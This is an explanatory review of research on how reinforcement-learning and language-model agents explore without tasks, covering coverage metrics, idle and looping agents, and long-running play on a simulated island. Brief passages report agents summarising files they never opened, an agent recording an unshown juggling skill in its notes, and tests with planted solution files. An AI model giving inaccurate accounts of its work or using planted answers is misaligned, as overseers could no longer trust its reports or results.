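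### Twenty-four objectives in one agent

Objectives are hard to compare when each comes with its own learning algorithm. In November 2026, Keller and colleagues put 24 objectives into the same agent: nine curiosity methods, four entropy methods and eleven competency methods. The agent learns a world model, which summarises what the agent has observed and predicts the consequences of its actions. The agent then trains its policies on imagined sequences of 15 steps.

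The intrinsic objective scores the states in these sequences, but its training signals don't update the world model, so it can affect the model only by changing what the agent experiences. Within each comparison, the agents also use the same policy-learning algorithm, settings and number of exploration steps. If one objective leads to a better world model, the most likely reason is that its agent collected more useful experience.

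Keller and colleagues repeated much of the comparison with three ways of learning the summary, or representation:

- **DreamerV3** learns to reconstruct the current observation from the summary.
- **NE-Dreamer** predicts an encoded version of the next observation.
- **R2-Dreamer** matches the summary to an encoded version of the current observation while discouraging features that duplicate each other.

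To make the methods share an agent, the researchers had to alter several of them, so their version of APT learns its features differently from the original. Competency methods also lose part of what they learned, because the task policy doesn't receive the skill number. If DIAYN has learned a skill that makes the body run, the agent can't simply select that skill when the task is to run.

In the largest experiment, DreamerV3 agents explored for a million steps in each of 25 control tasks, such as balancing and walking, observing mainly their own joints. With many of the exploration objectives, zero-shot scores matched those of agents trained on the task rewards. However, the summary score averages only the middle half of the tasks, so an agent could fail on six of the 25 without lowering it much.

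Craftax Classic, a faster version of Crafter, was much harder. After five million steps of exploration from images, the best method reached 51% of the task-trained reference. Many entropy and competency methods that had beaten random exploration in the control tasks did no better than it in Craftax, while a simple reward for prediction error did very well. Images alone don't explain the drop, because curiosity and entropy methods transferred well from images in a separate walker experiment. Keller and colleagues point to Craftax's long chains of dependent achievements. But the two experiments also differ in their actions and in how long the agents explored, so this explanation is uncertain.

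The walker experiment tested whether one period of exploration could serve several tasks. Agents explored in the environment for the standing task, and the researchers then tested them on standing, walking and running. They compared each explorer with an agent that had trained to stand:

$$G = 100 \times \frac{J_{\text{explorer}} - J_{\text{stand}}}{J_{\text{task}}},$$

where $J$ is the average return on the new task and $J_{\text{task}}$ belongs to an agent trained on it directly, about 553 for running. If the explorer's model supported a return of 300 and the standing agent's supported 190, the gain would be about 20%, although the explorer would still be far below 553. Curiosity methods had the largest gains overall. Competency methods did much worse from images.

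For few-shot adaptation, the researchers kept each agent's world model and stored experience but replaced its task policy with an untrained one. After 500,000 steps of practice in Craftax, the best agent, which had explored with Never Give Up (NGU), scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that had started from scratch. NGU multiplies short-term novelty by long-term novelty, so our robot gets little reward for entering a rarely visited room if it was there a minute ago.

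An agent without the exploration phase needed about 3.11 million steps to reach the same score, 6.2 times as many. But including the five million steps of exploration, the NGU agent took 5.5 million steps, so exploring first was slower for this one task. If a second task benefited equally, the totals for both tasks would be 6.0 million steps with exploration and 6.2 million without. Pratticò and colleagues likewise treat exploration as upfront work to spread over many tasks.

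Keller and colleagues conclude that curiosity with DreamerV3 is the strongest combination overall. They ranked all 24 methods from 0 to 100 in six settings and averaged the best four in each family, which gave 83 for curiosity, 65 for entropy and 53 for competency. Averaging only the best four favours curiosity over entropy, because it drops the five weakest of the nine curiosity methods but none of the four entropy methods. It doesn't explain the low score for competency, which had eleven methods.

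The family averages also obscure large differences within families. Across nine adaptation settings, ProtoRL gained an average of 25.8% of the task-trained score, compared with 23.8% for NGU and −1.7% for the altered version of APT. ProtoRL and APT are both entropy methods, so an objective's family is a poor predictor of how useful its exploration will be.

In a simulated kitchen with a robot arm, success depended heavily on the task. RND always succeeded at the microwave task, only ProtoRL had any success with the bottom burner (20%), and no method succeeded at the hinged cabinet task. Keller and colleagues treat the kitchen results as descriptive, partly because they ran different groups of methods with different versions of the code.

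The study shows that what an agent seeks while exploring affects its later performance. Because it doesn't compare measured amounts of coverage, it doesn't show whether the agents that did better had explored more broadly.

### When one experiment measures both coverage and reward

*Multi-Horizon Future Discovery for Physics-Informed Exploration* (October 2026) reports both. Its method, HTC², rewards an agent for reaching states up to 16 steps ahead that its model doesn't yet represent well. The researchers compared it with ICM, RIDE and E3B, which rewards observations unlike those earlier in the episode. They divided each simulation's physical states into bins and counted how many each agent had visited by the end of training. The tasks were to swing up a pole on a cart, catch a ball in a cup and spin an object with a finger.

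| Method | Pole: bins / reward | Ball: bins / reward | Finger: bins / reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTC² | 4,320 / 580 | 2,655 / 959 | 5,542 / 965 |
| ICM | 3,862 / 127 | 2,681 / 940 | 5,429 / 958 |
| RIDE | 3,760 / 0 | 2,732 / 964 | 5,412 / 956 |
| E3B | 3,385 / 0 | 2,665 / 946 | 5,514 / 928 |

On each task, the method with the highest coverage also earned the most reward. The rest of the coverage and reward rankings match for the pole but not for the ball or the finger. ICM came second in coverage and last in reward with the ball, and E3B did the same with the finger. The rank correlation between coverage and reward is 0.2 for the ball and 0.4 for the finger.

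These correlations are rough, since each is based on only four methods and most of the differences in reward are small. The published standard deviations for the ball and finger also fit two runs per method rather than the stated four. For the pole, ICM's mean and standard deviation are what we would get if one run scored about 507 and the other three scored zero.

The pole results also show that coverage can be a poor predictor of success. HTC² filled all 4,320 bins in every run, yet the runs earned very different rewards, with a standard deviation of 273.

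The experiment also cannot show that coverage caused the reward. These agents trained on the task and intrinsic rewards together, so success could have increased coverage. An agent that learns to raise the pole visits states with the pole upright, which a failing agent rarely reaches.

The direction of cause and effect is clearer when researchers collect the data first and train on it afterwards. *120 Minutes and a Laptop* (2026) does this with robots that learn to navigate to a place shown in a picture. The robots explored using different kinds of random movement. The researchers measured the entropy of the states and actions in each dataset, then trained navigation policies offline. In simulation, policies trained on one hour of data from a movement pattern with broader coverage succeeded about as often as policies trained on three hours from a narrower one.

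*Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) finds a similar link in scheduling, where an agent assigns jobs to machines to finish them all as early as possible. Random schedules covered 6.9 to 8.5 times as many state-action pairs as schedules from standard dispatching rules, and were of about the same quality. The trained agent's performance depended more on coverage than on the quality of the recorded schedules. The paper ties this to the fact that every decision receives a reward that matches the final objective exactly and all schedules have the same number of steps. A robot looking for a single hidden goal has neither advantage, and most of its exploration may provide no information about the reward.

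Coverage therefore seems to help when the extra states contain something the later task needs and the learner can reuse it, but it can hurt when the states contain nothing the task needs, as with the Jaco arm. This fits Hollenstein and colleagues' earlier result, in which higher coverage was associated with better performance in Mountain Car and worse in Reacher.

### What else a downstream score depends on

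An agent's score on later tasks also depends on how it represents its observations and how researchers train it after exploration. Changing one part of the test can change which method scores highest.

| Study | Change in the test | Best before | Best after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laskin and colleagues | From exact positions to images | APT and ProtoRL | ICM |
| Yarats and colleagues | From small to large datasets | DIAYN | ICM |
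| Keller and colleagues (walker, joint readings) | From return after a fixed amount of practice to practice saved | RND | ICM |

An explorer's data could also look poor simply because researchers chose the wrong algorithm to learn from it. Yarats and colleagues found that TD3, a standard algorithm not designed for fixed datasets, usually learned more from exploratory data than algorithms that were. But on data from an agent trained for one task, a version of TD3 adapted for fixed datasets did best.

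The amount of training between the two phases also affects the results. Keller and colleagues trained task policies inside the fixed world model for 5,000, 50,000 or 500,000 updates before letting them practise in the real environment. In Craftax, increasing from 5,000 to 50,000 updates improved zero-shot scores but worsened results after practice. Increasing to 500,000 didn't improve zero-shot scores further and made adaptation much worse. The agents had explored in the same way in every case, so exploration can't explain these differences.

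A shared agent reduces this problem because every objective gets the same training, but a particular representation can still suit some objectives better than others. In Craftax, competency methods did better with NE-Dreamer and R2-Dreamer than with DreamerV3, while the best curiosity and entropy results came from DreamerV3.

### Does choosing the tasks decide the winner?

A more basic objection is that a downstream task reintroduces a reward chosen by the designer, as a hidden game score does. In our eight-room house, finding the pantry would favour the patroller, stacking blocks would favour the builder, and turning on the fan would favour the tester.

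Researchers usually test each agent on many varied tasks, which makes it harder for an agent to win through a lucky match with one task. *TD-JEPA* (2025), for example, evaluates zero-shot methods in 13 environments with four to eight tasks each, and uses ExORL's high-coverage data in four of those environments.

How much the tasks differ matters more than how many there are. In all four of Laskin and colleagues' Jaco tasks, the arm has to reach a point, so an agent that learned to throw objects would get no credit for it. The weight given to each environment also matters. In Keller and colleagues' overall ranking, four of the six settings use the walker and two use Craftax.

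Theoretical work on reward-free learning goes further and looks for data good enough to learn any reward function. We can see where this leads with a simple set of tasks. Suppose every state $g$ in a finite set $S$ becomes a goal in turn, and an agent scores 1 if it can reach that goal and 0 if it can't. If it can return to every state it has found, its average score is

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{g \in S} \mathbf{1}[\text{agent has visited } g] = C,$$

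where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This is exactly the agent's coverage. Testing on every possible goal therefore removes the designer's choice of task but leaves the choice of what counts as a state, which also determines whether the builder or the patroller has the higher coverage.

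## How much of an environment do language-model agents discover without a task?

The program that runs a text-based environment records every room, object and permitted action, so researchers can list everything an agent could find. In the main test of this kind, Claude Opus 4.5 discovered about 90% of the listed items when a prompt told it to explore, while small open models found less than a third. In another experiment, researchers gave models folders of files, usually without a task. The models spent most of their turns looking around, often rereading files, and most runs without a task reached a limit before the model had written anything.

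### A checklist of things to discover

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, call their measure Exploration Checkpoint Coverage. They used three environments in which an agent types commands and reads the results. ALFWorld simulates rooms in a home, ScienceWorld a house and yard with scientific equipment, and TextCraft a crafting game with hidden recipes. For each version of an environment, a program goes through the reachable states and extracts three kinds of checkpoint: locations, objects, and actions that work, such as opening a particular drawer. It then removes duplicates and filters the list for relevance. With $M$ checkpoints $c_1, \dots, c_M$, the coverage of a run $\tau$ is the share of them that the agent reached:

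$$\mathrm{ECC}(\tau) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[c_i \in \tau].$$

A program scores each run by matching text, without a language model as judge. The agent gets credit for a location when it receives that room's description, and for an object when the object appears in the result of an interaction or examination. It gets credit for an action only when the action succeeds.

The mix of checkpoints affects which agent ranks first. Suppose the list for our eight-room house contains the 8 rooms, 12 objects (ten switches, the box of blocks and the television) and 12 actions (pressing each switch, lifting a block and turning on the television). The patroller sees every room but touches nothing, so it scores 8/32, or 25%. The tester gets one room, ten switches and ten presses, so it scores 21/32, or 66%. The builder scores 9%, because all its stacking and sorting counts as one action, lifting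 a block.

Failed actions earn no credit, even when the agent learns from them. In one ALFWorld run, an agent holding a book tried to pick up a laptop, failed, and worked out that it could carry only one object at a time. That rule is useful for almost any later task, but the failed attempt reached no checkpoint.

### What the models found

Each agent had no assigned task and could take up to 100 steps, or stop earlier if it considered its exploration complete. The prompt described it as a curious agent whose goal was to "fully understand the environment through systematic exploration", and advised it to try different actions and paths. The scores therefore measure how well a model can explore on request more than how inclined it is to explore.

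The table averages the results over the three environments. The last column shows how a second agent's success rate changed when it received the explorer's findings.

| Explorer | Steps taken | Coverage | Change in second agent's success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.7 | 89.5% | +8.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.7 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0 | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.0 | 28.5% | −2.2 |
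| Qwen3-4B after task-only training | 31.1 | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.3 | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after task-only training | 9.3 | 12.6% | −1.2 |

Each agent chose when to stop, so its score reflects both how long it explored and how efficiently. In ScienceWorld, Opus 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B both used about 98 steps, but Opus 4.5 covered 89.3% of the checkpoints and Llama covered 33.7%. Llama's low score there came from how it used its steps rather than from stopping earlier.

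Task-only training, which rewards a model only for completing assigned tasks, lowered coverage for both Qwen models. Qwen2.5-7B's coverage fell mainly because the model stopped after about 9 steps instead of 50. Qwen3-4B changed less consistently. In ALFWorld, it took almost twice as many steps after training but found slightly less.

Guan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Clearing the Fog*, suggest why such training narrows exploration. They studied shopping agents and counted exploratory actions, such as opening the next page of results or going back. These were about 0.1% of the actions in the human recordings used for training, because the recordings leave out most of the searching that comes before a good purchase. Agents trained on them almost never explored, so further training on the task reward had few examples of successful exploration to reinforce. Even after that training, exploratory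 actions were only about 0.1% to 1% of the total. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) likewise attributes agents' patchy knowledge of their environments mainly to a lack of incentives to explore, and less to trouble retrieving what they had seen.

Ye and colleagues' comparison has no random baseline, so we can't tell whether the small models explored better than an agent that picks valid commands at random.

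### Do the findings help another agent?

To test whether the exploration was useful, Ye and colleagues had each explorer summarize what it had learned, then put the summary in the prompt of an agent with a task. They call this procedure Explore-then-Act. The second agent was always Qwen3-4B, so differences in its success should come from the summaries. Without a summary, it completed 5.2% of the ScienceWorld tasks. A summary from Opus 4.5 raised that rate by 11.7 percentage points.

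The small models' findings lowered success in all 15 comparisons. Ye and colleagues attribute this to shallow or repetitive exploration, which fills the prompt with incomplete information. The 15 losses are weaker evidence of harm than they seem, because the comparisons share a few baselines, and a baseline that was high by chance would make every explorer compared with it look harmful. ALFWorld has 274 test tasks, so a success rate of 31% has a standard error of about 2.8 points, which is larger than any loss there. The losses listed for Qwen2.5-7B in all three environments are also identical to its losses when it used its own findings, so its row may not describe the fixed second agent.

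Coverage matches usefulness for the two strongest explorers but not for the weak ones. Qwen3-4B found more before task-only training than after, but its findings from before training were more harmful. A partial summary can mislead an agent if it omits the one fact a task needs, and counting checkpoints can't detect this.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* sets a stricter standard. A curious agent must predict how its environment responds, improve those predictions through interaction, choose actions for what it expects to learn, and retain the improvement. A written summary could be enough to meet the retention requirement. Coverage doesn't test whether the agent chooses actions for what it expects to learn, since an agent that opens every drawer in order scores as well as one that opens drawers to answer a question.

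### When coverage becomes the reward

Ye and colleagues next used coverage as a training reward. Their method, GRPO, runs a model several times in the same situation and strengthens the behaviour from runs that score above the group's average. Run $i$ receives the advantage

$$A^{(i)} = \frac{R^{(i)} - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R) + \epsilon},$$

where $R^{(i)}$ is its coverage and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If eight runs average 40% coverage with a standard deviation of 10 points, a run that covers 60% has an advantage of about 2. The main version mixed five task runs, rewarded for success, with every exploration run.

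| Training of Qwen3-4B | Task success, starting immediately | Task success, exploring first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Exploration only | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Both, five to one | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Training on exploration alone doubled the model's success on tasks, although it was never rewarded for completing one. Training on a mix of exploration and tasks worked better than training on tasks alone, even though a sixth of the practice went to exploration. But with five exploration runs for every task run, success in ALFWorld was 79.5%, below the 84.6% for task-only training.

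The mixed training also changed how agents failed. In unsuccessful runs, the rate of repeated actions fell from 63.4% to 24.9%, and the share of actions that sought information rose from 1.0% to 7.5%. In ALFWorld, the agent with mixed training covered more checkpoints than the task-only agent at every step limit tested. In one bedroom, the task-only agent declared itself done at its first step and scored zero, while the agent with mixed training used 49 of its 50 steps and scored 87%.

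After this training, coverage is no longer an independent measure of exploration, because we would be judging the agent by the reward it was trained on, a version of the earlier problem. A high score is good evidence that an untrained model looked around widely, since it has had no chance to learn what the checklist counts, but a model trained on the score may have learned which kinds of action earn credit. In our house, it might press every switch once and avoid informative failures, because only successes count.

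Task success is better evidence that the training taught something useful, because it is measured without the checklist. Ye and colleagues also altered ALFWorld by moving objects, changing what an agent must do before an action works, and adding decoys. The model with mixed training succeeded most often when it explored first, and its performance fell least. These tests still resemble the training environment, so they don't show that the model would explore an unrelated one well.

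### Evidence from newer models

Ye and colleagues tested nothing later than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Other researchers have tested later models with different measures. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Space*, placed models in simulated buildings with several rooms and asked them to build an accurate map in as few steps as possible. The models knew how many rooms there were and which objects to expect. In the text version, the researchers measured how far exploration narrowed down the objects' positions:

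$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(1 - \frac{\log_2 C_i}{\log_2 M}\Big),$$

where $N$ is the number of objects, $M$ is the number of positions each could initially occupy, and $C_i$ is the number still possible for object $i$. If an object could be in any of 64 places and the agent's observations leave 8, the score for that object is $1 - 3/6 = 0.5$.

Simple scripted explorers reached the target coverage in about 9 steps, while the models needed at least 14 and did not produce more accurate maps. In the version with images, GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% on questions about the space when it was given a prepared record of someone else's exploration, but 46.0% after exploring for itself. The gap was smaller for Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 60.5% with the record and 57.3% without it. Choosing where to look was therefore a separate difficulty from reasoning about what the model had seen.

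The gap between people and AI agents is narrow in ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals players have to work out. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) reports that people triggered 98.4% of the games' main mechanisms, while AI agents triggered between 87.4% and 95.3%. The human figure includes only completed games, which makes people look more thorough than they were. The games also have goals, so players had a reason to keep looking.

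A player can trigger a mechanism without understanding it. The same study looked for evidence that players had recognised each mechanism, and found it for 78.1% of mechanisms among people, 63.7% to 84.0% among models playing directly, and 41.2% to 93.1% among models inside a larger control program. The human figure is probably too low, because people had to think aloud and may have recognised some mechanisms without mentioning them.

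### Files to read and nothing to do

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) come closer to measuring inclination. They gave ten language models a folder of invented public-service records, such as proposals for a city budget or staffing tables for a hospital. Three of the four prompts set no task. One read "Do what you want.", another read "You have no assigned task.", and the third told the model to explore and decide what to do. The fourth asked for a short text file summarising the files in the directory.

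Each model could list, read and write files, run simple Python code, or end the run. Nothing in the folder changed unless the model changed it, and nobody replied. Each run had a time limit and a maximum of 50 turns. The researchers collected 2,400 runs, totaling 93,594 turns.

Fixed rules gave each turn one of nine labels based on what the model did. Exploration, which includes listing folders and reading files, accounted for 84.1% of turns. The model reread a file in 27.3% of all turns and read one of the scenario's main records for the first time in only 7.9%. These shares cover all four prompts, including the one with a task.

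The 84.1% figure is the share of turns spent on exploration, not the share of the folder covered. For a rough estimate of coverage, the published shares imply about 7,400 turns in which an agent read a main record for the first time. Even if all of these turns happened in the 1,800 open-ended runs, agents read an average of about four of the nine to eleven main records per run. The true number may be somewhat higher, because each turn has only one main label and some first readings may be counted under another.

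Kozachek and Srivastava then classified each run by what it had produced by the end.

| Outcome | Definition | Share of open-ended runs |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | Wrote no file and continued to the turn or time limit | 80.3% |
| Stopped after reading | Wrote no file, read at least five main files and chose to finish | 2.7% |
| Boilerplate | Wrote only very short or generic files | 6.3% |
| Grounded | Wrote something that could be checked, with no errors | 9.3% |
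| Contradicting | Wrote something that disagreed with the records | 1.4% |

The label "idle" is misleading for some of these runs, because it would apply both to an agent that carefully read every file and kept thinking until turn 50 and to one that listed the same folder 50 times. The models also had no way to ask a question. In 32.4% of open-ended runs, the model stated that it needed an instruction. In an ordinary conversation, it might have been sensible to stop there and wait.

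With the explicit task, 86.0% of runs produced a file or a self-chosen task, compared with 18.7% of open-ended runs. But only half of the runs with the task read any of the main records, compared with 96.9% of runs without a task, so many models summarised files they had not opened. A fifth prompt, "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing.", changed little, so pointing models to the material was not enough to make them act.

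The averages combine models that behaved very differently, and most of the ten were small or inexpensive. With the fifth prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which ran through a different program, was idle in 10% of its runs, while five of the other nine models were idle in every run. The high overall rate of idleness may therefore be a poor guide to how stronger models behave. Sonnet 4.5 was usually active but not reliable, since it wrote a file that contradicted the records in 35% of its runs with that prompt.

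### Loops and early stopping

An agent can have low coverage because it gives up or because it repeats itself. *Read and Ignore* reports both behaviors, though stopping was sometimes reasonable. Given the same prompt and files, Claude Sonnet 4 read each file once and finished at turn 9, while Mistral Small repeated its actions for all 50 turns and ended by rereading the file it had opened on turn 1.

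The design makes some repetition likely, because a model can read the dozen or so unchanging files well before turn 50 and then has to write something, finish or repeat earlier steps. But a shortage of material doesn't explain all the rereading. Models reread files on 13.9 turns per run in an earlier folder with only two files beyond the introductory ones, and on 17.7 turns per run in the fuller scenarios.

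Looping also accompanies failure in agents with tasks. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.69 between the probability of repetitive action loops and the success rate. The agent looped less and succeeded more often when its observations were moderately noisy, perhaps because slightly different observations prompted different actions. In an extreme example from Ye and colleagues, a task-trained agent tried to cool a mug in a fridge while standing somewhere else. It repeated the command for its last five steps, although each attempt returned a message that nothing had happened.

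Agents also often stop early. In *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (2026), giving up or answering too soon accounted for 75.1% and 85.4% of the failures of two small models that searched for things in images. A larger step limit wouldn't help an agent that stops long before reaching it.

An agent can also avoid both problems and still search narrowly. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B looked for the highest point of a hidden landscape. It often settled on a minor peak and spent most of its remaining tries close by. Each try was at a new point, so measuring the distance between tries would reveal the problem, but a test for exact repeats would not.

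### Discovering something and acting on it

*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer et al., 2026) tested whether agents use what they find. The agents did have tasks, such as fixing software or managing a calendar. The researchers put a complete solution in each environment, usually as a file called solution.sh, and recorded whether the agent saw it and, if so, whether it did anything with it. They use the term "environmental curiosity" for the tendency to investigate unexpected but relevant observations.

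They measured discovery and interaction with the same formula. If an event happens in $c$ of $n$ attempts at a task, the estimated probability that it happens at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

An agent discovers the solution if it appears in the agent's context, and interacts with it if one of the agent's commands refers to it. If an agent opens the solution in 4 of 10 attempts at a task, its interaction rate on that task is 40% for one attempt and 83% for at least one of three. The rates are then averaged over tasks. The table gives the rates for one attempt.

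| Benchmark | gpt-oss-120b: discovered / interacted | GLM-4.7: discovered / interacted |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 81.2% / 37.1% | 78.6% / 49.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 98.2% / 17.4% | 53.4% / 5.9% |
| AppWorld (everyday apps) | 97.5% / 0.5% | 100% / 0.3% |

In AppWorld, the agents read on a help page that a command "returns the complete solution to this task", but they almost never called the command.

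An agent might reasonably ignore such a file if it suspected a trap or thought that using it would be cheating. To check, Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 classify the written reasoning from runs in which the agent saw the solution but left it alone. GLM-4.7 found no case of suspicion, and on any benchmark, the agent said it preferred to solve the task independently in at most 4.9% of these runs. Usually the agent didn't mention the solution in its reasoning, or mentioned it and moved on. This evidence covers only what the models wrote down, and some of the runs GLM-4.7 classified were its own. The agents were able to use the file, however. When gpt-oss-120b was instructed in the prompt to find and run it, interaction on Terminal-Bench rose to 95%.

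With more reasoning, gpt-oss-120b interacted more often with solutions it had discovered. On Terminal-Bench, the rate rose from 17.7% at the lowest reasoning setting to 45.7% at the highest. Adding a dedicated file-editing tool improved performance on software repairs but made agents less likely to investigate the solution. Engländer and colleagues suggest that agents with such a tool start editing at once instead of examining their surroundings.

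A stronger model had a related problem in ARC-AGI-3. *Schema* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on ten hard games with and without a step that checks the model's predictions against what happens. Without that step, 58% of the model's actions continued a plan that an observation had already contradicted. In one game, it returned to an energy station it had already used up and ran out of energy.

Finding the information is the harder part in some tasks. *You Know What I Mean* (2026) asked agents to find items from vague references. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 found the right item in 72.0% of cases, and strong models usually chose the right item once they had found it. These agents were looking for the item, whereas nothing in Engländer and colleagues' tasks told the agents to look for a ready-made solution. This suggests that agents use what they are seeking much more readily than what they come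 across. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026) also found that the leading models increasingly struggled to identify what they didn't know in its Minecraft tests.

Kozachek and Srivastava placed problems in their records, such as overdue reviews and gaps in the data. In open-ended runs, nine of the models named at least one of these problems 72% of the time but worked on one only 4.3% of the time. Unlike most of Engländer and colleagues' agents, these models often noted what they found. Many also said they needed an instruction, so they may have been waiting for permission. If so, their low rate of action is a poor measure of their curiosity.

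## What do language-model agents choose to do over long runs without a task?

All thirteen island agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and started with the same files in the same place, yet they spent their thirty hours differently. Most climbed, built things and ran small experiments, while agent 12 laid patterns on the ground for most of its run. Agents using some other models did much less. To compare such runs, researchers have to decide what counts as one activity and separate the variety within a run from differences between runs of the same model and between models.

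### Thirteen copies on one island

The agents received the island as a text list of every object's position, size and colour. They could move, jump, stop, pick things up, place them and throw them. Each hour the control program restored the island and cleared the assistant's conversation but kept its files. The agents recorded events in one memory file and knowledge in another, and the program prompted them to update both five minutes before each reset.

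Cloos and colleagues added the resets because, without them, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idling loops. The varied activity over thirty hours therefore depends on both the model and the reset schedule.

In the second hour of its run, Agent 9 reached the Spire, the island's highest point, by using the rock as a step. It found that throwing the rock hard produces new cubes, and it spelled its name with 31 of them. After losing the ring in the sea, it built a heart as a memorial, and the next reset brought the ring back. Later it played versions of basketball and bowling and tested how jumping affects a throw. From hour 15, it laid a different pattern on the ground every hour.

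Eight of the thirteen agents reached the Spire, some as early as hour 2 and one only in hour 30. Four stacked at least ten blocks in a single column. Agent 12 did neither and never climbed. In its notes, it had recorded as verified that a jump lifted it only about 0.02 metres, and it had advised itself not to waste time on climbing. Other agents climbed with the same jump. Agent 12 reread its notes at the start of every session, so this one mistaken measurement may have kept it from climbing for the whole run.

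### Counting distinct activities

To build a timeline of each run, Cloos and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 divide every hourly transcript into stretches of at least five minutes and label each one. The labels came from a fixed list of 25 activities, such as tower, spiral, bowling and reaching the Spire, with separate categories for working on files, resting and service failures. If $a_1, \dots, a_n$ are the activity labels an agent has received by hour $t$, its cumulative count is the number of different ones:

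$$D(t) = |\{a_1, a_2, \dots, a_n\}|.$$

Cloos and colleagues plot the average of this count across agents. The curve can only rise or stay flat, and with this list it can't pass 25. When it flattens, the agents may have stopped trying new things, or they may be doing new things that fall under labels already counted. Agent 12's butterfly, anchor and sailboat all fit the label "drawing", and the list has only six labels for ground patterns. But adding a tenth block to a nine-block column can earn a second label, because the list separates towers from tall towers. Cloos and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed list limits how much diversity they can detect.

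The five-minute minimum also removes short attempts. If an agent spends an hour building and stops for four minutes to toss the ring at a post, the labeller counts the ring tossing as building. The same rule limits any switching rate calculated from these timelines. The researchers also drew up the list after watching recorded runs. If those were mostly Opus runs, the list suits Opus, and activities specific to another model would fall under one of five "other" labels.

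For a second count, Opus 4.7 read each agent's final memory files and marked which of 20 activities and techniques the agent had recorded. This picks up brief activities that the timeline misses, but it depends on accurate notes. Recordings of the island confirm all eight ascents of the Spire, but the notes on juggling were less reliable. Agent 10 recorded that it had kept two blocks in the air for ten cycles without a drop. It then tried fifty cycles and finished in 2.4 seconds, although a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to come down. Its program had been grabbing most of the blocks again just after releasing them. The agent noticed this and cancelled its record, but without the longer test its notes would still have listed a skill it had not shown.

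### Other models and a shorter prompt

Cloos and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models, and with Opus 4.7 under a much shorter prompt.

| Model and conditions | Agents | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, full prompt and character file | 13 | 30 | Wide range of activities, different in each run |
| Opus 4.7, short prompt, no character file | 5 | 30 | No clear difference in range |
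| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 30 | Much narrower; only one agent recorded building a tower |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 30 | Much narrower; no agent recorded a ground pattern |
| Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | 13 each | 10 | Signs of play, but weaker than in Opus 4.7 |

The character file, which describes the agent as curious and easily bored, seems to have been neither necessary nor sufficient for a wide range of activity. Opus 4.7 had much the same range without the file, while GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 had a narrow range with it.

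The prompt may still have influenced the agents, because removing the personality file left much of the encouragement in place. Agents without the file still had memory templates with instructions to record techniques and knowledge, and whenever they stopped, they received a message telling them to continue doing whatever they wanted. Five runs are also too few to detect a moderate difference.

Opus 4.7 ran inside Anthropic's Claude Code, GPT-5.5 inside OpenAI's Codex and Kimi K2.6 inside Kimi Code, each with its own default instructions and tools. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or working on their files, but we can't tell from these runs whether the model or the program it ran in was responsible.

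### Criteria for play

Cloos and colleagues ask whether the agents were playing, using criteria from philosophy, psychology and the study of animals. The criteria concern behaviour and leave open whether an agent enjoys anything.

| Criterion | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent sets itself unnecessary rules or obstacles | Agent 1 hopped around a circle of eight cubes without touching the ground |
| It returns to an activity in a changed form | Agent 1 progressed from throwing and catching to its own versions of juggling |
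| It treats objects as something else | Agent 10 laid out a clock face and stood on it as the hour hand |
| It pursues goals for their own sake and holds them lightly | Agent 10 cancelled its juggling record and tried again under stricter rules |

A later model, Claude Opus 5, scored the first ten hours of runs by Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.7 without being told which model produced each run. It picked out episodes and rated each from 0 to 100 on every criterion. On the criterion for self-made rules, moving a ball towards a target would score 0, and requiring the ball to bounce exactly three times before each attempt would score 50. Opus 4.7's total was about five times Haiku 4.5's on each criterion.

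These totals are sums over episodes, so they depend on both how many episodes an agent had and how playful each one was. For example, six episodes rated 50 add up to 300, while two rated 100 add up to 200. The totals also depend on where the judge divides one episode from the next.

Playfulness differs from breadth. Agent 12's long series of figures can score high on playfulness because the agent kept returning to an activity in changed form, but the series adds little to the count of distinct activities.

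### What the agents learned

After the thirty hours, Cloos and colleagues gave each agent a fresh island and one hour for each of four set goals. They compared the results with those of thirteen agents whose memory files were blank.

| Goal | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build more than two five-block towers | 8 of 13 succeeded | 2 of 13 succeeded |
| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
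| Throw a block onto the Spire from the ground | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar scores | Similar scores |

The model's weights were identical in both groups, so the notes must account for any real difference. To check this, the researchers erased particular entries from three agents' files and ran each version five times per goal. Without its notes on making cubes with the rock, agent 2 built two towers on average instead of six, and its other scores did not change. Agent 7 built taller towers after losing an entry in which it had wrongly recorded that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them.

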